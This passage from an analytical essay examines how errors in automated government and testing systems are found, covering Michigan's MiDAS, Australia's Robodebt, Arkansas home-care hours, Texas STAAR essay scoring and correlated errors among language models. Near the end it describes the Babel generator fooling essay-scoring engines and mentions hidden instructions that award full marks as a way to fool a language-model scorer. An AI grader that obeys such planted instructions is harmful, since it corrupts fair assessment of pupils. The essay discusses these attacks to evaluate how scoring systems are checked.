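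Complaints also failed to reach people who could act on them. When someone called the collections unit to dispute a finding, staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because agency policy did not allow transfers between phone lines. The head of collections testified that she knew nothing about the error rate. In Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess*, Gray described hearings at which the agency conceded that it had no evidence of fraud. Conceding a case helped that claimant but did not change the rule that had produced the accusation.

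A rise in fraud findings could also look like success, because the agency had wanted to catch more fraud. The fund that held its income from penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, as Michigan Public reported in *State review*. There is no direct evidence that the money delayed the decision to stop. But an agency that expects its new system to find more fraud needs an outside figure to judge how much is too much. Gray offered one, putting fraud at only 2 to 3 per cent of benefits paid.

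Geskey objected to the decision rules, staff noticed that the results were implausible, and trained employees took over every fraud decision once the software stopped. None of this points to deskilling. The agency had people who could recognise the error, but no routine that required them to look for it or required managers to respond.

Stopping the software did not correct its old decisions. In January 2017, the agency went to court to prevent Cahoo's bankruptcy from cancelling her debt. About a month later, a reviewer overturned the fraud finding against her.

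### Why staff could decide the cases again

The agency could decide the cases again because it still had people who could apply the law and had kept the files, including employers' wage reports, replies to the questionnaires and the record of each stage. Twenty-two months was a short time for skills to decline, particularly as staff had continued to handle some cases. The Michigan review is therefore weak evidence about what an agency could do after twenty years of full automation.

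Reviewers sometimes had better evidence than MiDAS. In 15 per cent of the reversals reported in May 2017, they had reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5 per cent, they used information that had arrived after the first decision. Some reversals therefore reflect evidence that was missing when the first decision was made. A person deciding the case that day would also have lacked it, unless they had asked for it.

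The staff knew they were checking fraud findings from a discredited system, so the review was not blind. They also worked for the agency that had made the mistakes. Their error rate is unknown, and a second reviewer might have decided some cases differently. But the reviewers did not reverse everything, and they upheld more than half of the staff-assisted cases.

Giving each person a correct decision required re-deciding all the cases. But a random sample of 100 unappealed findings would have been enough to discover the problem, because it would probably have contained about 70 that staff could not support.

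The review covered only people whom MiDAS had accused, so it could not measure how much fraud the system had missed. A later state audit found errors that favoured claimants, which appeals would rarely have revealed. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, the agency had set penalties too low at least 49.4 per cent of the time, and had missed or miscalculated them in 84 per cent of a sample of 25 cases. The auditors blamed incorrect programming.

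### The settlements and the new system

The federal lawsuit filed in April 2015 ended in February 2017, when the agency agreed to reforms that included obtaining wage records it could match to particular weeks. The Legislature had already passed a bill to stop the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer had detected a discrepancy.

In August 2017, the agency announced refunds of $20.8 million. Democrats in the state House objected that the refunds did not cover other losses, such as court costs. A separate class action, *Bauserman v. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency*, led to a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. The parties reached it in 2022, according to Bridge Michigan, and a court approved it in January 2024.

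The plaintiffs in *Cahoo* had less success. Lawson refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone MiDAS had accused, because the system had harmed people in different ways. In 2023, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* that Moffett-Massey and Geskey were immune from the remaining claims. It did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices had been constitutional. Claims against two contractors were still pending then.

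Gray later became the agency's director. Under his leadership during the pandemic, the agency removed fraud controls from MiDAS to pay a surge of claims faster. Auditors then called for better human intervention.

The state hired Deloitte in 2023 to replace MiDAS for $78 million, according to StateScoop's *Michigan selects Deloitte for $78 million unemployment system upgrade*. It planned to launch the new system, now called MiUI, in 2025, but later scheduled the tax part for February 2026 and the benefits part for 9 November (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2026). The benefits part has since opened, after a week-long shutdown in which officials transferred claimants' records, according to CBS News' *What Michigan residents can expect from state's new unemployment benefit system*. The agency's current director, Jason Palmer, expects MiUI to improve fraud prevention. To test that, the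 agency would have to check both the people MiUI flags for fraud and a sample of those it does not flag.

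## Errors found by tribunals and courts in Robodebt and Arkansas home care

Michigan's agency discovered the scale of its mistakes by deciding the cases again. In Australia and Arkansas, agencies kept using automated systems to make benefits decisions until the people affected had challenged them in tribunals and courts.

### Twenty thousand files a year, then twenty thousand letters a week

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme in which Australia's Department of Human Services claimed back welfare payments from people whose declared earnings did not match tax records. Pilots began in 2015, and the scheme reached full scale in September 2016. Catherine Holmes later led a royal commission (a formal public inquiry) into it. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview from her report.

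The department had compared declared earnings with tax records for years, but a mismatch only prompted an investigation. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, asked the recipient whether there was a simple explanation and, if not, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department could claim a debt only after these steps.

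Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the tax figure themselves, usually online. If they did not respond, could not explain the difference or confirmed the figure, the system spread their earnings evenly over the period, as Michigan's software had done. It then calculated a debt and could add a 10 per cent penalty. Australian law bases benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, so averages are good evidence only for people with steady earnings.

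The department planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At full scale it sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files officers had reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaged earnings.

In 2014, the department had already compared averaged debts with debts calculated by hand and found that just over 95 per cent of the amounts differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). This gave managers a strong reason not to treat averages as proof. It does not mean that 95 per cent of the debts were false, because some differences may have been small and some people may have owed money anyway. In the same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that debts based on averaging might not comply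 with the law. Officials then left averaging out of the proposal they sent to the Cabinet and wrote, falsely, that the method of calculation would not change.

### 431 rulings

People could take a disputed debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members reviewed the decision afresh. At the first tier, hearings were private, the department did not normally attend, and the tribunal did not publish its rulings. The commission counted 431 first-tier rulings between 2016 and 2022 in which members questioned whether averaging could prove a debt, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech by an Australian judge (Kyrou, 2024). In about 114 others, members accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. That may have been correct, for example if the person had confirmed earning the same amount every fortnight.

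Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. He had asked the department to address specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing, but it did not attend and left two questions unanswered. In The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, he recalled knowing almost from the start that "it was a simple issue". The tribunal still had people who could recognise the error after the department had removed its officers from most decisions.

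The department obeyed each ruling and disregarded the reasoning behind it. When a tribunal member set a debt aside, staff gathered other evidence and corrected that person's debt, while the system continued to average everyone else's earnings. Three things made this easy:

- The department did not appeal. Its lawyers had found no legal error in the rulings, and an internal recommendation from May 2018 opposed one appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".
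- The department did not mention the rulings in later cases. Because they were unpublished, the next claimant had to make the same argument from the beginning.
- The law required the secretary of the Department of Social Services, its most senior official, to take account of relevant rulings, but nobody told the secretary about these.

The manager of the department's appeals branch told the commission that she had not read a key ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She said that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person, so volume alone is a weak excuse, although the staff had other work. But only about 60 rulings a year questioned averaging, and these would have been easy to miss unless someone sorted decisions by their reasons.

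Appeals were also slower than other warnings. In a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a tribunal source estimated that Robodebt cases took at least six to eight months to reach the tribunal. In December 2016, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the minister to explain how averaging produced wrong debts. By January 2017, the media had published many accounts of people whose debts were demonstrably wrong.

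The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded in April 2017 that the debts were accurate given the available information. For many people, that information was the averaged tax figure, so the Ombudsman had accepted the input that caused the error. Ministers and officials then cited the report against their critics.

### Two cases in the Federal Court

The government changed its position only when claimants went to the Federal Court, which could rule publicly on whether averaging was lawful. In the first case, *Masterton*, government solicitors advised in March 2019 that averaging could not establish the debt. The department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a ruling.

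In September 2019, the Solicitor-General gave similar advice about averaged earnings in general. On 19 November, the responsible minister announced that the government would stop relying on averages alone. Shortly afterwards, the government finalised a settlement in the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared that averaged tax data could not establish a debt.

An agency can avoid some adverse rulings by cancelling the debt whenever a strong case approaches judgment, so a lack of such published rulings is poor evidence that its decisions are sound.

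In 2020, the government promised to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly $2,000 each, and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. The tribunal had questioned averaging in about one ruling for every 880 people who received a refund. The refunds do not measure the error rate either, because some of these people had probably been overpaid, though the government could not show by how much.

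### Compensation and reform

The government settled a class action in November 2020, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that two of the six people referred to it over Robodebt, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Both were senior officials when the government adopted the scheme.

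The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider introducing a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and giving a public body the power to audit them. Under the framework, agencies would explain in plain language how a system works, give people a clear way to seek review, and make the system's rules and algorithms available to independent experts. According to Services Australia, the agency that now runs welfare payments, the government accepted all 56 recommendations in November 2023, some only in principle. Accepting the recommendations to consider these changes did not commit the government to making them.

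Changes to the appeals system have gone further. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024. In his speech on the bill that created it, Kyrou described powers and duties that would have made Carney's ruling harder to ignore. The tribunal must publish rulings with significant legal conclusions and can compel an agency to attend. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers and can refer important cases to a senior panel. Other members must consider the panel's decisions in similar cases.

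Kyrou thinks such a tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017. He acknowledges that the department could still have settled to avoid a panel ruling, but the president could have alerted ministers anyway. These reforms help a tribunal report problems, but it can still find them only through the cases that people bring.

### From a nurse's visit to 23 categories

The Arkansas Department of Human Services pays for care that lets disabled people live at home instead of in a nursing home. Before 2016, a registered nurse interviewed each person, completed a 286-question survey and decided how many hours of care to allow, up to 56 a week (Calo and Citron, *The Automated Administrative State*, 2021).

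In 2016, the state began making the decision with an algorithm licensed from InterRAI, a non-profit group. A software company turned the algorithm into a working program, which sorted people into 23 categories, each with a set number of hours. Officials expected the program to be cheaper than nurses and to avoid the favouritism nurses might show.

Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer, sued on behalf of people whose home care hours had fallen by an average of 43 per cent. A cut of that size would reduce the maximum of 56 hours to about 32. Some severely disabled people went hours without help eating, using the toilet or taking medicine.

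De Liban worked out how the algorithm reached its answers by comparing its code and the assessment handbook with the cases of more than 150 people who had asked him for help. He found several faults:

- It recorded an amputee as having no foot problems, so a missing foot counted as a reason for less care.
- It took no account of whether people could walk, how often they fell or whether they had been incontinent.
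- It gave a person with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia the same hours as a person with quadriplegia alone.

Someone without nursing experience can see that an amputee may need more help than a person with healthy feet. But De Liban could see only the cases of people who came to him, and other faults may have affected people who did not.

### A calculation repeated in court

Brant Fries, who had written the algorithm, testified at the federal trial. De Liban asked him to work through the case of one plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, by hand. His result did not match the program's, and the state's lawyer conceded that the system had made "a mistake" in her case.

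The errors De Liban had found, such as the treatment of amputees, were flaws in the algorithm itself, so repeating the calculation correctly would reproduce them. In Jacobs's case, the program had departed from the algorithm. Fries testified that there were 17 pages of code, and that someone had to translate its logic into whatever software the vendor used. A programmer could have checked that translation before launch by running invented cases through both the original code and the vendor's software.

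Fries admitted that there were probably other undetected mistakes and offered no systematic way to find them. According to Calo and Citron, the agency and its partners also conceded that they had failed to detect the errors the litigants found, and that in many cases they lacked the expertise to do so. The plaintiffs' lawyer told the court that finding the mistake in Jacobs's case had taken hundreds of hours and thousands of dollars.

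Some of this account comes from De Liban, who had an interest in making the agency look incompetent. The concessions about Jacobs's case are stronger evidence because the other side made them in court.

Officials had never understood the algorithm, and only months after the change, the nurses could presumably still assess a patient, so the missing expertise was not a result of deskilling. If a nurse had assessed Jacobs again, the difference in hours might have suggested an error, but it would not have shown whether the cause was the algorithm, the program or ordinary variation between assessors. To find the cause, the agency also needed someone who could follow the code.

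The federal judge barred the agency from automating home-care decisions until it could explain the reasons for them. The agency continued, so De Liban sued again in state court. In May 2018, a state judge ordered the agency to stop because it had not told the public, when it made the rules, that a computer would replace human decision-makers. The agency then tried to reinstate the system through an emergency rule, and the judge held it in contempt.

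Both orders concerned the agency's procedures, so neither court had to determine how many people had received the wrong number of hours. About 47 per cent of recipients had their hours cut under the new system, according to De Liban, but some cuts may have been justified, and some people who kept their hours may have needed more. The rulings had little effect elsewhere. Officials in New York were still using the same algorithm when Calo and Citron wrote.

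### What a 90 per cent success rate can mean

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, 500 people appeal, and a tribunal that is always right finds in favour of 450 of them. Then 90 per cent of the appeals succeed, but the system's error rate could be 5 per cent or 50 per cent.

| | If 5% are wrong | If 50% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Successful appeals | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Wrong decisions that nobody appealed | 50 of 9,500 | 4,550 of 9,500 |
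| All wrong decisions | 500 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 |

The appeal figures are identical in both columns. On their own, they show only that between 450 and 9,950 decisions were wrong, an error rate of 4.5 to 99.5 per cent. Narrowing that range requires checking a random sample of the 9,500 decisions that nobody appealed.

As in Michigan, people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but others with equally strong cases may never do so. In Robodebt's 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department. The department wrote to former recipients at old addresses or through online accounts they might no longer check, and some first learned of a debt from a debt collector.

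People who did know about a debt often could not understand it, because the notices did not explain the calculation. They also needed evidence to dispute it, but the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months, and the scheme went back about five years. Some employers had closed, and some recipients did not want to ask a former employer because asking would reveal that they had claimed benefits. Others paid money because they could not prove that they did not owe it.

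Arkansas claimants could see that their home care hours had fallen, but the agency could not tell them why. A nurse's decision is easier to dispute because she can say what she saw and how she weighed it.

Appeals also miss mistakes in people's favour. Someone in Arkansas who received too many hours had no reason to call De Liban. In Australia, averaging could hide real overpayments by making a few fortnights of high, undeclared earnings look like modest earnings throughout the year.

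Appeals are better at revealing what kind of error a system makes than how often the error occurs. One well-reasoned ruling by Carney was enough to show that Robodebt's method could not prove a debt, and the same fault could affect everyone whose earnings varied. After that, the department did not need an estimate of the error rate to know that it should check the other debts it had raised.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine

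Correcting mistakes one appeal at a time may also make a system less accurate overall. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines four justifications for entitling people to have a person decide their case, including better accuracy across the whole population, and concludes that none supports a general right. He proposes that people should usually have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which they could enforce in court.

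Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had a machine-learning tool that was very good at identifying defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city returned to human judgement, which was much less successful at finding them.

Appeals can do similar harm if the reviewers are less accurate than the machine. Suppose a machine gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong, and 1,000 people appeal to officials who get 10 per cent of cases wrong. If the people who appeal are typical, 50 of their decisions were wrong before the appeals and 100 are wrong afterwards, so the total rises from 500 errors to 550.

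But if people with wrong decisions are more likely to appeal, 300 of the 1,000 might have been wrong to begin with. The same officials would reduce these to 100, and the total would fall to 300. Let *n* be the number of appeals, *e* the machine's error rate among the appealed cases, and *r* the reviewers' error rate. Then:

- change in total errors = *n* × (*r* − *e*)

Appeals therefore increase errors only when *r* is larger than *e*. A machine that is more accurate than its reviewers overall can still be less accurate than they are on the cases that people appeal.

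Robodebt very probably did not meet this condition. The department's own comparison had found that averaged debts almost always differed from those calculated by hand, and tribunal members could ask for payslips. Their rulings helped too few people, but there is no sign that the rulings made the debts less accurate.

In Arkansas, neither the nurses' error rate nor the algorithm's is known, and officials may have been right to worry that nurses favoured some patients. If two nurses often give the same patient different hours of care, sending every appeal to a nurse could replace one set of errors with another. Correcting the program's mistake in Jacobs's case carried no such risk, because the algorithm itself determined the right answer.

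Huq's alternative has a clear advantage over individual appeals, because a successful claim that the whole system is unreliable could help people who never received a letter or did not know they could appeal. However, it is difficult to decide what the system has to be calibrated to. In statistics, estimates are well calibrated if they match the truth on average. For instance, among the fortnights in which a system estimates earnings of $500, actual earnings should average $500.

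Robodebt's averages could pass that test. Over the whole period, they add up to what the person earned, so the estimates that are too high balance those that are too low. The debts can still be wrong, because high earnings in one fortnight do not remove a person's right to benefits in another. A court would have to require accurate debts instead of accurate average earnings. To test that, someone would need to collect payslips for a sample of people and calculate what each one owed, much as the department's compliance officers used to do. (Huq was also writing about machine learning, while Robodebt applied a fixed formula.)

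In the Arkansas case, Fries described using statistics to explain why one person's care cost more than another's. An algorithm could predict those costs well and still give people too little care, like the American health programme that used past costs as a stand-in for illness. The number of hours of care someone needs is partly a matter of judgement, so testing calibration would require nurses to review a sample of patients blind.

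The right Huq proposes would also depend on someone going to court. De Liban needed more than 150 clients' cases to work out what the Arkansas algorithm was doing, and a claim about its overall accuracy would have required at least as much evidence. The right would work better if the agency had to test its system regularly and publish the results.

A federal court in Idaho came close to requiring this in a case that Calo and Citron also describe. The state had built its own tool for setting disabled people's care budgets, and more than 18 per cent of the records it was based on contained incomplete or unbelievable information. The agency knew the tool would give up to 15 per cent of people too little money, but never checked how many people the tool had underfunded. The court urged the two sides to agree on regular accuracy tests, and held that the agency needed a robust appeals process to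 correct the errors that would remain.

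## Essay scoring, where human marks define the error

If a machine gives a ten-year-old's essay 3 points out of 10, the score is wrong only if trained markers would have given a different one. Human marks are therefore the only standard available for detecting errors in essay scoring. Benefit decisions are different because an agency can usually check them against a payslip or the text of a regulation.

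The experts often disagree. In spring 2024, Texas had two people mark each essay in a random sample of about 288,000. They scored ideas from 0 to 3 and conventions, such as spelling and grammar, from 0 to 2. Depending on the school grade, the two markers gave the same score for ideas on 60 to 69 per cent of essays and for conventions on 66 to 74 per cent, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*.

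*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) defines an essay's true score as the average of the marks that trained markers would give it. If half would give it 3 and half 4, the true score is 3.5. A machine that gives 3 disagrees with half the markers but is only half a point from the true score. Nobody can observe the true score directly, but several markers can estimate it.

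### How an engine learns to mark

A scoring engine is trained on essays that people have already marked. The one in Texas, made by Cambium Assessment, measures features of each essay, such as spelling, sentence variety, paragraphing and some aspects of meaning, and learns which combinations of features go with which marks. One model learns to predict the first marker's scores and another the second marker's, and the program combines the two. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the Texas Education Agency had collected 3,000 responses for this training, each with two rounds of human scoring.

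The engine's only standard of good writing comes from the markers. If they all undervalue humour, it will probably learn to do the same, and comparing its scores with their marks will not show this as an error.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Developers approve a scoring engine based on how closely its scores match human scores on essays it was not trained on. Suppose a person and an engine each grade the same 100 essays as pass or fail.

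| | Machine passes | Machine fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Human fails | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 85 essays, but two markers who passed essays at random would also agree on some. The human passes 55 per cent and the machine 50 per cent, so chance alone would produce agreement on half the essays. Kappa is the share of the remaining, non-chance agreement that they achieve:

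- observed agreement = (45 + 40) ÷ 100 = 0.85
- chance agreement = (0.55 × 0.50) + (0.45 × 0.50) = 0.50
- kappa = (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Plain kappa counts a one-point difference as heavily as a five-point difference. Quadratically weighted kappa squares the differences, so one essay with scores three points apart counts as much as nine essays with scores one point apart. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between the two sets of scores to the average squared difference expected by chance. With only pass and fail, coded as 1 and 0, this is again 1 − (0.15 ÷ 0.50) = 0.70.

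The usual thresholds come from 2012, when Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, set out guidelines for approving engines. Casabianca and colleagues give three criteria from that paper:

- The weighted kappa, or the correlation, between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- Machine-human agreement should be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans.
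- The average machine and human scores should differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

The criterion is set at 0.70 because its square is 0.49, which means the engine accounts for roughly half the variation in scores. The machine in the example only just meets it. Its pass rate is 5 points lower than the human's, an acceptable difference of about 0.10 standard deviations. Checking the second criterion requires the kappa between two humans, which the table does not contain. The machine is close enough if two humans would reach 0.78 on these essays, but not if they would reach 0.85.

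An engine can satisfy the usual measures and still predict true scores badly. Casabianca and colleagues mention a question on which the weighted kappa was 0.86 and the average scores almost matched, but the engine could predict only 25 per cent of the variation in estimated true scores. Calculating that percentage requires several human marks for at least some of the essays, so it depends on people even more than kappa does.

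Williamson and his co-authors wrote their guidelines for engines that complement human scoring in important tests. The writing section of the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants, has long worked this way. A person and an engine score each essay, and a second person marks it if the two scores are too far apart. Every essay therefore has a human mark that could expose an error, although the check will miss errors that the person and the engine share. Texas, by contrast, let the engine alone score most essays.

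### Who marks the essays in Texas

Pupils in Texas take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), which can affect whether they graduate and how the state rates their school. A redesign greatly increased the number of written answers, and in December 2023 the state began using the engine to score them. The Texas Tribune reported that the agency had hired about 6,000 temporary markers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024.

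The state first tried the engine on spring 2023 answers, all of which people had marked. The engine matched the human scores at least as often as two humans matched each other, according to Education Service Center Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* (2024).

The engine now scores every answer, and people also mark at least a quarter of them. In spring 2024, people marked 28.2 per cent of 9.69 million answers in reading and English, for three reasons. The totals below combine the Texas Education Agency's figures for short answers and essays.

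| Why a person marked the answer | Answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| The engine had low confidence in its score | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| The engine flagged something unusual | 222,471 | 2.3% |

Markers review answers blind, without seeing the engine's score, and their mark becomes the final one. Only the random sample can show how well the engine scores ordinary answers. The low-confidence answers have a high estimated chance of being scored wrongly, so including them would make the engine look much less accurate than it is.

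On short answers in the random sample, the engine matched the final human score 87.1 per cent of the time, while two humans matched each other 84.8 per cent of the time. On essays, the final score for ideas is the sum of two marks and runs from 0 to 6. The engine matched the human total exactly on 49 to 59 per cent of essays, depending on the grade, and was off by at least two points on 7 to 13 per cent. The weighted kappa was still 0.86 to 0.92, because most differences were small compared with the spread of scores.

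The human markers would not always have met the 0.70 criterion themselves. On conventions, the weighted kappa between two markers was below 0.70 in four of the eight grades. The engine's two models agreed with individual markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other, and often slightly better. The models can agree better because training on thousands of marks averages out some of the markers' inconsistency.

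These results are good evidence that the engine can imitate Texas markers, but they probably flatter it a little:

- After the test, Cambium retrained the engine on part of the random sample, including 17 per cent of the essays, and the main results cover the whole sample.
- Cambium also tested it on answers that it had kept out of the training. But the answers supplied for retraining were mostly ones on which both human markers had agreed, so they were probably easier to score.
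- For short answers, the comparison is between the engine and a final score that an expert had settled if two markers disagreed. That is a steadier target than another marker's first opinion.

The random sample also leaves out answers that receive an automatic zero, about 10 per cent of essays in 2024. The engine gives zero, for instance, to essays of eight words or fewer and to those with at least 80 per cent of their text copied from the question or reading passage. A programmer can check whether the engine counts words correctly, but people would have to mark a sample of these essays to judge whether one with 80 per cent copied text deserves zero.

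### Rescored tests in 2026

Texas schools can ask the state to have a person mark a test again. They pay $50 if the score stays the same and nothing if it changes. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reported 2,758 requests about written answers on reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026, the state raised more than 13,300 scores.

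The engine had given 58 per cent of the corrected scores, and people had given the other 42 per cent. If people marked about 28 per cent of answers in 2026, as they did in 2024, a human score was nearly twice as likely to be corrected as a machine score. The corrections are therefore not evidence that the engine was the worse marker. They do not show that people were worse either, because people receive the answers that are difficult for the engine to score, and schools do not choose tests at random.

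A higher second mark doesn't prove that the first was a mistake. Two trained people disagree so often that many scores would change even if the first marker had been human. Schools are also more likely to pay for a review of a score that looks low, and the results depend heavily on which tests they choose. KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) reports that 34 per cent of more than 5,100 rescored tests in Dallas received higher scores, while 24 per cent (144 of 597) changed in Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, a smaller district.

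The agency reported that less than 0.5 per cent of written answers changed, but this is not an error rate either, because the requests covered only about 2 per cent of the 3.2 million pupils who took the reading tests. As with appeals in Michigan and Australia, the decisions that nobody challenged could contain many more errors or very few. The random sample is a better guide because neither schools nor the engine determines what goes into it.

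Since December 2025, the state has also automatically sent essays to people for rescoring when a pupil is one point below the next performance level, as the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* announced. This puts human effort where a single point matters most, but it cannot correct a score that was one point too high and moved a pupil into a higher level.

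A September 2026 correction gave about 27,200 pupils extra credit for brief typed answers that the engine had not scored, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). The agency gave the example of experts deciding to accept "ferst" for "first", which shows that whether even a one-word answer is right can depend on what people decide to accept.

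As of October 2026, the engine still scores most written answers. Texas will replace STAAR in the 2027–28 school year, but the new tests would use the same mix of automated and human scoring, according to the Washington Examiner's *Texas legislature replaces STAAR Test with three new tests*.

### Nonsense with long words

In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or Babel, to challenge essay-scoring engines. Babel turns a few keywords into grammatical but meaningless prose full of long words. Commercial engines gave its essays high marks, including 5.4 out of 6 for one about privacy.

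In real pupils' essays, rare words and varied sentences tend to go with good ideas, so an engine can predict human marks from them without following the argument. Babel produced essays that had rare words and varied sentences but no ideas. Hardly any pupils write like that, so high agreement with human marks on ordinary essays could not have revealed the weakness. A person had to think of the attack, and people had to recognise the essays as nonsense.

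Researchers at ETS, which makes the GRE's engine, later developed a filter for Babel essays, but a filter trained on one generator may miss another. The Texas engine flags unfamiliar vocabulary, repeated text and some unusual combinations of scores. No flag specifically targets fluent nonsense in ordinary words, though one uses a statistical model that might catch some. The agreement results come from real pupils' answers, so they don't show whether a new version of Babel would fool the engine. A modern language model would probably recognise Babel's essays as meaningless, but other tricks could still fool it, such as hidden instructions to award full marks.

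### When the last human marks are gone

If Texas stopped all human marking, it could not calculate kappa, compare average scores or estimate true scores for new essays. The engine would keep producing marks, and its confidence ratings would still look normal, because they predict whether a human would agree, based on earlier human marks.

The state would also lose the ability to interpret a change in results. Let *q* be the change in the quality of pupils' writing, as trained markers would judge it, and *g* the change in how generous the engine is. Then:

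- change in the average machine score = *q* + *g*

Suppose the engine's average score rises from 5.0 to 5.4, while the average from human markers, who score a random sample each year, rises from 5.0 to 5.1. Then *q* is about 0.1 and *g* about 0.3, so most of the apparent improvement comes from the engine. Without the human marks, only the total of 0.4 is known. The markers must apply the same standard in both years, so they also need to re-mark some old essays.

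In Houston, about 5 per cent of fourth graders scored zero on the written part of the test in 2021, but about 54 per cent did in 2023, according to Texas Public Radio's *Most written responses on STAAR exams will be graded by a computer* (2024). The pandemic had disrupted schooling, and the test had moved fully online and changed its format. People marked the 2023 essays, so the scoring engine did not cause the rise. If the engine had been introduced a year earlier, people could easily have blamed it, and human marks on a sample of essays would have been needed to show that it was not the cause.

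Critics blamed the engine for a jump in zeros in its first round of scoring, in December 2023. The agency replied with several reasons for the jump, including that many of those pupils were retaking the test.

An agency without new human marks can run last year's essays through this year's engine. The essays have not changed, so any difference in scores must come from the software. But *g* can also grow while the software stays the same, if pupils learn to write what it rewards. Duncan Klussmann, an education professor quoted by Texas Public Radio, worried about this kind of formulaic writing. Rerunning old essays would not detect this growth, because pupils wrote them before learning what the software rewards.

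Old human marks also become less useful as the test changes. The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* describes every question as its own research project, because scoring engines need more training and validation for new questions. It also says that simulations suggest scores may become less comparable over time, though there is little evidence from real tests.

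If Texas stopped using human markers, it could probably assemble a new panel within months, because it trains temporary staff each year and teachers read their own pupils' essays. That would be much harder if teachers had also handed their everyday marking to software for twenty years. Even a capable new panel might apply a different standard from the old one, unless the state had kept marked essays to train it with.

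### A second AI model instead of a human marker

A cheaper proposal is to have a different AI model mark a sample of essays and treat its scores as the benchmark. Whether this would work depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions with known answers. In one set of results, from 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set, from 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

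Models from the same company shared more errors, but choosing models from different companies did not guarantee different errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. Kim and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Goel and others, which measured similarity differently, reached the same conclusion about more capable models.

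Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, however, because some wrong answers are tempting and even people working independently choose them. Where the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error. This could explain part of the rise in shared errors among accurate models, because they make fewer genuine mistakes and so a larger share of their counted errors comes from the key.

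The closest test to essay marking had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs by hand and measured the difference between each model's ratings and the human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65.

That figure probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. If the human rating is too low, both models appear too high, which makes them look alike. Even if the two models and the human all made independent errors of the same typical size, the models' departures from the human rating would have a correlation of 0.5. To separate shared model errors from human ones, the study would have needed several human ratings for each résumé, the same requirement that Casabianca and colleagues identified for essays.

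A second model that shares a scoring engine's errors looks like a better benchmark but finds fewer of the engine's mistakes. Suppose each gives the wrong result on 1,000 of 10,000 pass-or-fail essays.

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 100 | 600 |
| Only the engine wrong | 900 | 400 |
| Only the second model wrong | 900 | 400 |
| Agreement between them | 82% | 92% |
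| Engine errors that a disagreement reveals | 90% | 40% |

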